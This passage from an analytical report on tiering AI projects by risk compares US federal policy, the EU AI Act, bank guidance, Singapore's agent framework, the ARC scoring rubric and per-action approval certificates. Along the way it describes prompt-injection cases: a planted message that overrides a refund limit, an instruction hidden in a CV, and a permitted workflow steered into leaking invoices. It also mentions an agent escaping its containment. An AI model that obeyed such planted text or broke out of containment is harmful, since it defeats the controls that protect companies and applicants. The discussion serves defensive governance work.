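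### Novel systems have no record

Risk scores usually multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability. Black and Baldwin distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. They also assume that a typical low risk is simple, well understood, fairly easy to put right and not much contested. A new kind of agent isn't well understood when a team first proposes it, even if the team expects little harm.

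At the end of 2025, a reviewer assessing an AI agent would have found little evidence of how often similar agents fail, because few companies were using agents at scale. Gerut cites Dev Rishi of Rubrik, a data security company, who had met executives from 180 companies. About half of the companies were experimenting with agents, 25% were moving prototypes into production and 13% were scaling them up. The rest hadn't started, and no company had reached what Rishi calls autonomous AI. Some will have progressed since, and Rishi's contacts may not represent companies in general.

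This objection applies much more to agents than to summarisers, which hundreds of organisations now run. It is strongest against schemes that sort uses only by size of harm. BCG's scheme is less open to it because it also sends uses that are new to the company to its deepest review.

### What full review would fix

Reviewing every project in full would best address understated risk, because teams would gain nothing by calling their projects harmless. It would also catch many faults in novel systems, but only those that reviewers think to look for.

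Deep review of every use would do less about accumulation and shared access. A reviewer who examines 150 uses one at a time can miss risks that arise from the uses together. Somebody has to list which uses depend on the shared model, and compare each tool's permissions with what it needs to catch the overpowered account. A company could do both for every use without spending a week on each, so these objections support a few universal checks more than uniform deep review.

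Supporters of sorting point out that uniform review also spreads reviewers thinly, and Black and Baldwin cite evidence that inspections can have little effect on whether firms comply. They nevertheless think it dangerous to ignore low risks, and they devote much of their article to ways of monitoring them with few resources, such as registration, self-reporting and random inspection. The regulators they surveyed mostly took a cruder approach, using the same methods as for high-risk sites but less often.

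The SBA's experience also counts against a blanket stop. In September 2026, the inspector general found that the agency had no finished AI strategy and no policy on generative AI, and had not convened its AI governance board, although it had been revising its AI policies since at least April. The rules that were supposed to end the pause were not yet finished. Managers said they had spent the past year improving computing and networks first, which may have been sensible. But the fraud pilot was still missing from the inventory, so the pause delayed work without giving the agency a complete picture of its AI.

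### The case for adoption first

People who favour adoption first think organisations overrate what they can learn from a review. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in federal adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

The best argument for adoption first is that organizations learn by trying AI. Joe Croghan, who works on informatics at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), thinks technical teams shouldn't ask employees how they could use AI, because "I don't think they know." He wants the teams to find out where the work breaks down instead, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Look Beyond AI Pilots to Build Mission-Ready Capabilities* (2026). If users can't describe the use in advance, a reviewer who relies on their description will assess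 the wrong thing. Croghan also saw a benefit in AI helping NIH reach the point of failure in days rather than months, though he said a research body naturally tolerates more risk than most.

A trial is more likely to reveal a common fault than a rare one. If a fault appears in a share *f* of cases, the chance that at least one appears in *n* cases is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A trial of 300 cases has a 95% chance of showing a fault that occurs once in 100 cases. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the chance is about 3%, and reaching 95% would take roughly 30,000 cases. Early use therefore reveals everyday errors quickly but is unlikely to reveal rare disasters. Reviewers can search for rare faults directly. For example, a tester who suspects that a refund agent will accept a forged supervisor's note can write one and test it without waiting for a customer to try it.

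Supporters also argue that most pilots are reversible, because an organisation can switch the tool off. Agencies do stop using AI systems. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had retired about 9% of the roughly 3,600 uses they disclosed. But switching a tool off only prevents further harm. If a screening tool wrongly rejects an applicant during the pilot, ending the pilot doesn't give the applicant the job. Reversibility is therefore a weak argument for piloting tools that make decisions about people outside the organisation, though it is a good one for tools whose output only colleagues see.

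The remaining argument is that delay also does harm. OPM reports in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post promoting its hiring advice, that the federal government takes 87 days on average to hire someone. OPM found that agencies were "overly cautious" in how they read the high-impact rule. Waiting hurts applicants who need a salary and offices that are missing a colleague. But 87 days is how long hiring takes now, and delaying AI does harm only to the extent that AI would shorten that time.

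Staff shortages make this argument stronger. A strict reviewer tends to compare an AI system with a careful person doing the same work. Rojas thinks the Department of Agriculture no longer has enough such people, and wants AI tools to do the work and report back. If he is right, some offices are choosing between an imperfect tool and a backlog, and a reviewer who ignores the backlog will overestimate the safety of rejecting the tool.

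The main weakness of the adoption-first case is that the organisation learns from its mistakes, but the harm can fall on customers or applicants who never agreed to take part. Kathleen Peters of the credit-data company Experian expects such harm on a large scale. "I actually think something bad is going to happen," she told the panel that Gerut reported, predicting breaches, rogue agents and more regulation afterwards.

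### The US federal compromise

The US government has tried to combine the adoption-first view with strict checks in one policy. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on 3 April 2025, directs agencies to "lean forward" on AI and remove bureaucratic requirements. But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* finds that much of the earlier protection survived. The new memorandum merged the older categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into a single "high-impact" category, and kept the testing, impact assessments and waivers.

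Under M-25-21, the "principal basis" test for high-impact AI covers decisions and actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on one of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
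- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB also lists 15 kinds of AI use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the chief AI officer why the use doesn't fit the definition. The agency must publish a summary of that decision, and the chief AI officer can reverse it at any time.

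A high-impact use must meet seven minimum practices. Before launch, the agency tests the system and completes an impact assessment. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must sign it. After launch, the agency monitors the system for harm. It must also train operators, provide human oversight with a fail-safe where practicable, offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, and give users and the public a way to comment. If the agency can't meet these practices, it must stop using the AI or obtain a waiver. The chief AI officer must justify each waiver in writing, renew it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

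An agency that struggles with one of the required practices can relabel the use more easily than it can get a waiver, because relabelling doesn't have to be renewed every year. The April 2026 results fit that incentive but don't prove that agencies acted on it. FedScoop found three reclassified uses at two agencies and hardly any waivers. Other agencies complied by cutting back. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.

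The memorandum exempts certified pilots from the full set of practices, so an agency can try a high-impact system on real people before it has finished the full assessment. OMB requires pilots to be limited in scale and duration but sets no maximum number of users or days. The SBA could have called its fraud model high-impact and still run the pilot, if its chief AI officer had certified the pilot. The label would have mattered more once the agency wanted to go beyond a pilot. In January 2026, the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a fraud prevention pilot. In July, it said that it was expanding its anti-fraud work with the company.

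Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer certifies pilots, grants waivers and can overrule a high-impact label. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes these same officials as "change agents and AI advocates". The independent reviewer examines the impact assessment, which an agency writes only after it has accepted that a use is high-impact. The decision about whether a use is high-impact therefore gets less independent scrutiny than later decisions, even though the other safeguards depend on it. Publication and inspectors general make up for some of that, as they did at the SBA.

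The policy has changed little since. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* added a separate rule requiring agencies to write certain principles into their contracts for language models. OPM's August 2026 advice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, still applies the high-impact test from M-25-21.

### Supervised trials with real users

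A supervised live trial is meant to give each side what it wants most. The system handles real cases, so the organisation learns from use. Someone outside the project team watches the results and can stop the trial, and limits on users, sums of money and time contain any damage. In 2025, the UK's FCA set up such a scheme, AI Live Testing, in which financial firms try out AI systems in live markets with the regulator's support.

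Under the earlier formula, immediate approval is cheaper than review when the chance of danger, *p*, is below *D*/(*D* + *H*), where *D* is the cost of delay and *H* is the possible harm. People who argue about sorting mostly disagree about *p*, which nobody knows for a new system, whereas a trial reduces *H*. If the retailer tests its refund agent on 300 volunteers, with at most one 50-dollar refund each, it can lose no more than 15,000 dollars in refunds. With a delay cost of 5,000 dollars, immediate approval of the trial makes sense if the chance of danger is below 25%. For an agent that could lose 5 million dollars, the threshold is about 0.1%.

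This only works if software outside the agent enforces the 50-dollar limit. If the limit is just an instruction to the agent, a planted message might get the agent to ignore it, and *H* is as large as the account. Limits also help less when the harm isn't financial. Screening only 50 job applicants in a trial limits how many people can be wronged, but each of them loses as much as they would in a full launch. For such uses, it matters more whether people can opt out and whether someone will review their case again.

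The federal pilot exemption resembles a supervised trial but has weaker supervision, because the agency's own chief AI officer approves it and no outside regulator follows the results. At the Library of Congress, employees test proposed applications in a sandbox before the library commits to them. This protects the public better, but the library learns less because employees don't behave like customers.

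Like early use, a 300-case trial will probably miss a one-in-10,000 fault. Strict reviewers can therefore accept a trial as a way to gather evidence and still object when a manager treats a good result as proof that the agent is ready for 6,000 cases a day. Supervisors are also scarce, and a regulator can watch only a limited number of firms at once, so supervised trials suit agents with serious powers but are wasteful for another low-risk tool such as a summariser.

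### What each side concedes

The two camps' proposals are more alike than their rhetoric suggests. OPM, while urging agencies to use more AI, reminds them that a high-impact label "is not a prohibition on adoption." Anex-Ries, from the stricter camp, makes the same point and calls OPM's guidance generally a positive step. Tsipursky would let agencies widely deploy assistants that only advise people, with ordinary controls, and asks for independent evaluation only before an agent can, for example, run code on live systems or alter important records. Rojas, who wants fewer people in the loop, would let an agent run alone only with minimal privileges, network analysis and continuous monitoring. Croghan wants NIH to build shared policy and data controls now, because later "it'll be like herding cats."

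The two sides still disagree about three matters of fact. One is how well anyone can sort AI uses by risk. Among federal agencies, Veterans Affairs has 90 deployed high-impact uses, while the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) identified none. The agencies do different work, which explains some of the gap, but the SBA's count was wrong if its inspector general is right. An organisation could test its own sorting with little effort by having two reviewers sort the same requests separately and counting how often they disagree. If they disagree often, the strict side has a strong case for widening the middle tier.

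The two sides also disagree about what tests prove. Strict reviewers trust a deliberate search for faults, while adopters trust the record of ordinary use. These methods find different faults, so the choice between them should depend on which faults would do the most harm in a given system. Frequent small errors matter most for a summariser, and ordinary use will reveal them. Rare large losses matter more for a payments agent, and an organisation that relies on ordinary use will discover the fault only after losing the money.

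The loss from delay is the least settled of the three. Gary Barret of the State Department estimates that its in-house AI tool saves users about two hours a week, according to MeriTalk. If that holds, a team of 50 that waits three months loses about 1,300 hours of work, far more than a short review would take. The loss is much smaller if the saved time doesn't turn into more or better work, and Barret warns against treating time savings as the only measure of success.

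## What should decide the risk tier

Two reviewers may put the same request in different tiers because one asked what the system is for and the other asked what it can change. Organisations and governments sort AI uses in four main ways: by purpose, by importance to the organisation, by the system's power to act, and by a score that combines several factors.

Two invented systems at one company show how much the choice of criterion matters. A ranking tool ranks job applicants based on their applications. It can't write to any system or contact anyone, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. A database agent administers the company's order database, changing settings, deleting old records and giving staff access without anyone approving each step.

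### Purpose

The EU's 2024 AI Act classifies AI systems mostly by purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU product laws. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

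Recruiting and selecting people is on the list, so the ranking tool is covered whatever the recruiter's role. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it doesn't alter what the system is for. Under OPM's August advice, a US agency could reach the opposite answer about the same tool if an official independently reviewed the evidence on each applicant.

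Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a draft.
- It compares finished decisions with earlier ones to find patterns or deviations, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
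- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The ranking tool meets none of them. The European Commission doesn't accept scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific evaluation of a case as preparation. Even if the tool met one of the conditions, it wouldn't be exempt, because the exemption never covers profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely job performance. A tool that only put every CV into the same layout would probably qualify, since it doesn't evaluate anyone. One vendor could therefore sell an exempt formatter and a high-risk ranker to the same HR department.

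A system can lose the exemption by profiling people it wasn't bought to assess. In one of the Commission's examples, a system checks hiring decisions for departures from a company's usual pattern. That could meet the third condition, but the system loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The provider makes the first judgement about whether the exemption applies to its own product. It must write down its reasons before it sells the system or puts it into service, and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the written assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that mislabelled a system to avoid the rules. These deterrents are stronger than those for an internal form. The Commission also rules out any separate assessment of harm, so a system that meets one condition may count as posing no significant risk even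 though "certain risks might remain."

Under the draft guidelines, the Commission treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't escape the rules by dividing recruitment among five agents with one narrow task each. Another paragraph more broadly denies the exemption to any system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". Read literally, that could make the CV formatter high-risk because an agent calls it. The paragraph refers back to the earlier rule, so the Commission probably means the narrower version, but the final text should make this clear. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

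#### What the list leaves out

Administering an order database isn't a listed use, so the database agent would normally not be high-risk, however much data it could delete. The list does cover safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which might matter to a company that runs such infrastructure. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

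The agent could still become high-risk because of its advertising. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the sales material suggests them. An all-purpose office agent could therefore be high-risk because its brochure doesn't exclude hiring, while a specialised agent with full control of the database is not. A customer can also take on the provider's duties, for example by turning a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking applicants.

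A system outside the listed uses can cause large losses without being classified as high-risk. Mills and colleagues put an assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans in their strictest permitted class. Under the Commission's draft, it would not be high-risk if it assessed only companies, even if an owner's personal creditworthiness backed the loan. Data protection law still applies to all these systems, whether or not they are high-risk.

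#### The new dates

The high-risk requirements for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were slow to set up assessment arrangements.

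A ranking tool already on the market in December 2027 will not have to meet the requirements until its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company that buys a ranking tool in 2027 may therefore get one that is high-risk by purpose but that nobody was required to test as high-risk, so the company's own reviewers would have to test it.

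### Importance to the organisation

US bank supervisors focus more on how much a bank depends on a model. Guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, covered how banks should build, check and control the models they use for tasks such as credit scoring. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a narrower, risk-based text.

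The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the new guidance, describes it as most useful for models that support a bank's significant business lines, operations, services and functions. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. They say practices that suit one bank may not suit another that uses a model for a different purpose. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank for not following it.

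Sorting databases by importance is sensible. An agent that administers the order database could stop the company from trading, while the same agent on a database of old marketing photographs could cause little more than annoyance. A rule based only on the agent's permissions could treat both cases alike.

Importance to the organisation is a poor criterion for the tool that ranks job applicants. A company that fills 50 jobs a year could manage without the tool, so its managers would probably call it unimportant, even though it might be important to the applicants it ranks last.

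The bank guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving," whereas novelty is a reason for deeper review in BCG's scheme. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It therefore covers a bank's statistical model for scoring loan applicants but not a language model that does the same job, although nobody has shown that the language model is safer.

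That doesn't free banks from managing the risk. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, quotes a footnote in which the agencies expect a bank's own risk management practices to guide its controls for tools outside the guidance. Two American Banker opinion pieces differ slightly in emphasis. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* stresses how much bankers must now work out for themselves, and *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* stresses that they still have to do it. Both points seem right. A bank can keep its old validation standards for agents, but it can't point to a supervisor's text to settle an argument with a product team.

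The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, covering agentic AI in particular. Such a request collects opinions, so it would not by itself provide guidance on how a bank should classify an agent.

### Power to act

Singapore's IMDA released its framework for agents on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found no other formal framework dedicated to agentic AI at the time. The framework begins with assessing and bounding an agent's risks. An organisation can limit the agent's action space and autonomy, among other things.

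The database agent's action space is everything its account can read, change or delete, and its autonomy is complete. The company could reduce the action space by removing the permission to delete records, or reduce the autonomy by making an engineer approve each deletion. The agent's purpose is the same in all three versions, but the damage it can do without anyone noticing is very different.

Basing the risk tier on power to act gives project teams a useful incentive, because a team that wants a quicker review can remove permissions, which makes the system safer. If the tier depends on purpose instead, a team can narrow the task, as the CV formatter does, but it can also just describe the same task differently.

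IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the update separates structural and rule-based controls from controls that work through a model or a prompt. Only the first kind reduces the action space, just as only software outside the refund agent could enforce its 50-dollar limit. IMDA also now counts third-party agents and system complexity as factors that make failure more likely, so two agents with identical permissions may differ in risk.

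Autonomy is harder to establish than action space because it depends on what the approvers do. The updated framework recommends monitoring how often people reject the agent's actions and how long they take to respond. If engineers approve every deletion within two seconds, the agent is close to fully autonomous, regardless of the autonomy level on its approval form.

#### The authority ladder

Tsipursky, the consultant who wrote about agents' credentials for FedScoop, proposes a three-level "authority ladder" for US federal agencies. It is one person's proposal and not agency policy, but its levels are specific enough to use.

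| Level | What the system may do | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Read approved information, analyse it and propose outputs, while a person remains responsible for acting | Ordinary controls on data, privacy and accuracy, plus human review |
| Bounded | Take reversible actions in a tightly limited environment | Short-lived credentials, minimal access, full logging, and approval before it crosses into more important systems |
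| Consequential | Run code on live systems, reach sensitive networks, contact outsiders without review, alter important records, or make decisions with legal, financial, security or operational consequences | Independent evaluation of capability and security, strong isolation, continuous monitoring, fast withdrawal of credentials, and rehearsed incident response |

Each agent would have an authority statement listing its credentials, network reach, data access, permission to run code, ways of contacting outsiders, and the actions it can take without approval. Officials would have to approve any increase in that authority. Unlike this scale, Gartner's has a separate level for agents that act with approval.

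The database agent belongs in the highest risk tier. If it worked on a copy of the database that engineers could restore, it would be a bounded agent, and if it only suggested changes, it would be advisory.

Whether the ranking tool belongs at the top level, which includes decisions with legal consequences, depends on how the recruiter uses it. If 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the first 20 applications, the tool has in effect rejected the other 380, even though it only reads and proposes, which would seem to place it at the bottom level. An authority statement wouldn't show this, because the tool's permissions don't indicate how many applications the recruiter reads.

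The strongest argument for sorting by power is that a reviewer can check it. An engineer can look up what an account is allowed to do, but a reviewer mostly has to take a stated purpose on trust. The weakness is that a capable agent may do more than its permissions suggest. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent escaped the environment that was meant to contain it. Tsipursky asks for independent evaluation of capability at the top level for this reason. A company that relied only on permissions would give an agent the same tier whether it ran a weak model or one that is good at breaking into systems.

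### A scored mix

Scoring seems to avoid these gaps because it can include everything at once. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores each agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve factors.

| Factor | Scores 1 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | One task | The whole enterprise |
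| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Can execute transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Third-party or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | Enterprise-wide or public-facing |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
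| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Regulated or most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Combines nothing | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several tools or external routes |

The assessor also picks one of five autonomy levels. The framework then puts an agent in Tier 3, the top tier, if any factor scores 3 or the agent has the highest autonomy level. Otherwise, the agent is in Tier 2 if its highest factor score is 2 or its average factor score is at least 1.5, and in Tier 1 if every factor scores 1.

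Liu and colleagues keep the average to separate low from medium risk, but it never affects the tier. If every factor scores 1, the average is exactly 1. If the highest score is 2, the agent is in Tier 2 whatever the average, and if any factor scores 3, it is in Tier 3. Leaving autonomy levels aside, the tier is the highest of the twelve scores.

Liu and colleagues defend this strict rule on principle, arguing that no number of low scores should offset one high one. An average could hide a serious danger, since an agent that scores 3 for irreversible actions and 1 for everything else averages only 1.17. They also think that early flagging lets developers build safeguards sooner, though they acknowledge that the rule may discourage useful products.

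The drawback is that most agents land in the top tier. Of ARC's seven example types, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. If each of the 12 factors independently had a one in ten chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents (1 − 0.9^12) would be in the top tier. Remembering a conversation or reading internal documents is enough to rule out Tier 1, so an ordinary office chatbot is in Tier 2. A company using ARC could not put 75% of requests in a self-service class, as BCG hopes.

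#### Would two assessors agree?

Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation. Their paper gives detailed wording for each score but doesn't test whether several people would score the same agent alike. Disagreement matters because a single different score can change the tier. If an assessor wrongly gives a 3 on 5% of factors, an agent that deserves none has a 46% chance of landing in the top tier. An agent with several real 3s is less likely to be placed too low, since the assessor would have to miss all of them. ARC will therefore tend to delay harmless agents more than it lets through dangerous ones.

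The paper's examples suggest that the rubric's wording leaves room for error. The transaction agent makes purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems. By the rubric's wording it should score 3, which would move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3. One table puts coding assistants that only suggest code in Tier 1, but when the paper scores such a tool, it comes out in Tier 2. These are small slips in a new framework, but its own designers made them, and a busy product manager would probably make more.

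A rubric of this kind can also leave out the most important feature, which is whether an agent's output affects someone's job, credit or benefits. None of the twelve factors covers this. ARC has a separate checklist that includes credit decisions and financial transactions, but the answers affect only the recommended controls, not the tier.

### The two cases compared

The table below applies each basis to the two cases. If the ranking tool uses a language model, the bank supervisors' guidance covers neither case, so the second row uses only their idea of importance.

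| Basis | Ranking tool | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (EU AI Act) | High-risk, with no exemption | Not high-risk in an ordinary company |
| Importance | Low for a company that hires modestly | High, because orders stop without the database |
| Power to act (authority ladder) | Bottom level, if the recruiter really decides | Top level |
| Scored mix (ARC) | Tier 3, if CVs count as regulated data | Tier 3 |

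Judging the two systems by purpose puts them in the opposite order from judging them by power to act. Under ARC, both are in the same tier, but the CV-ranking tool is there because CVs contain sensitive data. An assessor who classed CVs as only confidential would score them 2, and the tool could drop to Tier 2 even though its effect on applicants would be the same.

The order reverses because the two bases count harm to different people. If the database agent deletes a month of orders, the company bears much of the loss, notices it quickly and may be able to restore a backup. If the ranking tool marks down good applicants, the company and the applicants may never find out. It makes sense for a law to concentrate on harms that companies have little reason to prevent, and for a company to worry about an agent that could stop it trading. A company that copies the legal list as its internal tiers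 will check the database agent too little, and one that uses only the authority ladder will approve the ranking tool with little checking.

### What combining them would cost

The obvious fix is to give deep review to any use that either basis flags, but this would take more reviewer time. The imaginary company with 200 requests a year spent about 426 reviewer-days in total when 16 requests needed deep review at 20 days each. Suppose purpose flags those 16 and power to act flags 20, including six of the same requests. The company would then do 30 deep reviews, and its total would rise by 65% to about 700 reviewer-days.

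The total would be about 505 days if all 16 requests flagged by purpose were also among the 20 flagged by power, and about 821 days if none were. A company can easily find its own figure by applying both rules to last year's requests before it adopts either.

It can also avoid much of the extra review time, because the two systems need different tests. Reviewers of the ranking tool should check whether it treats similar applicants alike and whether rejected people can get a second look. For the database agent, they should check whether the limits on its account hold and how fast engineers can restore deleted records. Suppose each set of tests takes half of a 20-day review. The 10 requests flagged only for purpose and the 14 flagged only for power then take 10 days each, and the 6 flagged for both take 20. The company then spends 462 days on reviews in total, about 9% more than when it sorted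 by purpose alone.

That figure is optimistic because the two kinds of risk overlap. The ranking tool can't write to anything, but it still needs some security testing because an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the tool to rank them first. The order database contains customers' personal details, so its reviewers also need to ask some questions about risks to people. If this extended each half-review from ten days to 13, the total would be 534 days. That is still well below 700, and the company would have checked each system for its most likely serious fault.

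## Whether one approval at the start is enough

An approval applies to the system that reviewers examined, and most AI systems keep changing afterwards. The retailer's summariser might have passed a quick check because it could only read cases and write summaries for staff. A year later it may have new tools, a different model and ten times as many users, all under the old approval. A company can send a system back for review when it changes. It can also check each action as the system takes it, so that less depends on the original approval.

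### How a system leaves its tier

New tools are the clearest example of a change that can raise a pilot's risk after approval. If an engineer lets the summariser send replies to customers, it can do harm without anyone acting on its output. Access to more data can also raise the risk, even if the summariser can't take any new actions, for example if it starts reading personnel complaints.

A model update is harder to notice because the system's permissions stay the same. Tsipursky's FedScoop article on the authority ladder notes that OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its first broadly deployed model at the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability on its own scale. Moving an agent to such a model would make it more dangerous, although the agent's authority statement would still be correct. An update can also make a system worse at its ordinary job, perhaps because the new model applies the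 returns policy differently.

A pilot's risk tier also changes as it grows, and pilots often become permanent systems without anyone deciding that they should. In McKinsey's podcast interview *Trust in the age of agents*, the consultant Rich Isenberg says companies should limit pilots to six to 12 weeks and tie them to a business case. With an end date, companies have to decide whether to keep the system.

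Users can also raise a system's autonomy themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped the prompts. A company that had approved Claude Code at Gartner's "act with approval" level could have had many staff running it well above that level without any request reaching a reviewer.

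Two people who use the same agent can also need different rules. Isenberg's example is a data analyst agent that one employee uses on highly sensitive data and another uses on ordinary data. He would give each employee temporary access that fits the task.

### Reassessment triggers

The following changes should send an approved system back for review.

| Change | Why the old tier may be wrong | What to check again |
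|---|---|---|
| The system gets a new tool or permission to write | It can do more damage | What its account can change, and how staff would undo it |
| It reads a new data source | It may expose private data or meet planted instructions | Data access and resistance to hostile text |
| The supplier or the company replaces the model | It may make new mistakes or have new abilities | Results on past cases, and whether its limits still hold |
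| People stop approving some of its actions | It has more autonomy | Who can still stop it, and how fast |
| Users or cases exceed the approved number | Small errors add up and reviewers fall behind | Reviewers' capacity and the loss limit |
| A pilot reaches its end date | The approval covered only a small trial | Everything the larger use requires |
| Staff start to rely on its output to decide about people | Its purpose has changed | Fair treatment and the right to a second look |
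| It does something that its approved limits should have made impossible | The approval rested on a false assumption | The assumption, before the system runs again |

Repeating the full review after every trigger would take too much reviewer time. The imaginary company with 200 requests spent about 426 reviewer-days on the original approvals. If its supplier updates a shared model four times a year, repeating every review each time would take another 1,702 reviewer-days a year. The company could instead rerun past cases automatically for all 200 uses and have people spend two days per update on each of the 16 riskiest. That would add 128 reviewer-days a year, or about 30% of the time spent on the original approvals. The original review should produce the automatic tests as well as a decision, so that they are ready before the first update.

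Triggers also work only if someone notices the change. A company will probably learn of a new tool if engineers have to request access to it, but it may not learn that a supplier has altered a model or that an employee has clicked "don't ask again".

### Control of each action

The fourth view of approval avoids this problem by controlling the action itself. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, argues that the organisation that authorises an action and bears its consequences should have the final say over it. Wang mainly argues against giving that authority to the developers of the most capable models, and doesn't discuss risk tiers for projects. But the argument also applies to them, because many of the facts that make an action dangerous only become known when the agent is about to take it.

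Wang gives ordinary examples of questions that a team can't answer on a form months in advance. When an agent sends a document to an outside law firm, the company needs to know whether the destination is a corporate or a personal account and whether anyone has approved that firm for that legal matter. When an agent changes a live system, the company needs to know which services depend on it and whether staff can reverse the change. When an agent gives a contractor temporary access, the company needs to know who may grant the exception and when it expires.

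The design that Wang favours comes from an earlier paper, *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026). For each action *a*, software keeps a record, called a certificate:

*C*(*a*) = (*E*(*a*), *Q*ᵣ(*a*), *Q*ₕ(*a*), *P*(*a*), *I*(*a*))

Here *E* describes the action in a standard form, *Q*ᵣ holds receipts from the software that ran it, *Q*ₕ holds approvals and the facts about who is accountable, *P* holds what an auditor needs to replay the action, and *I* holds data for checking the record's integrity. For a refund, *E* might give the amount and the customer, and *Q*ₕ the name of the manager who approved it. The software fills in the record at five checkpoints: whether the action is admissible, when it opens, what it assumes, who approves it and how it ends. The format doesn't depend on any one supplier, so a company can apply the same rules to agents from several.

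Wang bases the argument on public frameworks, company surveys and the scenarios above, and doesn't test whether companies that work this way have fewer incidents. Wang also admits to being closer to this design than to its competitors. Wang concedes that a developer should decide whether to release a dangerous capability at all, and that a supplier's own controls may be enough for a while if a company uses one supplier for low-risk internal actions. The second concession still requires somebody to sort actions by risk. So does the retailer's refund agent, which handles 6,000 cases a day, too many for people to examine. Controlling each action therefore moves the sorting from projects to actions. More facts are available at that point, but a reviewer may have only seconds to use them.

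A gate on actions also misses two kinds of risk. The tool that ranks job applicants takes no action that a gate could stop, so the company would never have to decide anything about it. Several actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction gets the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the only problem is where the file's contents came from.

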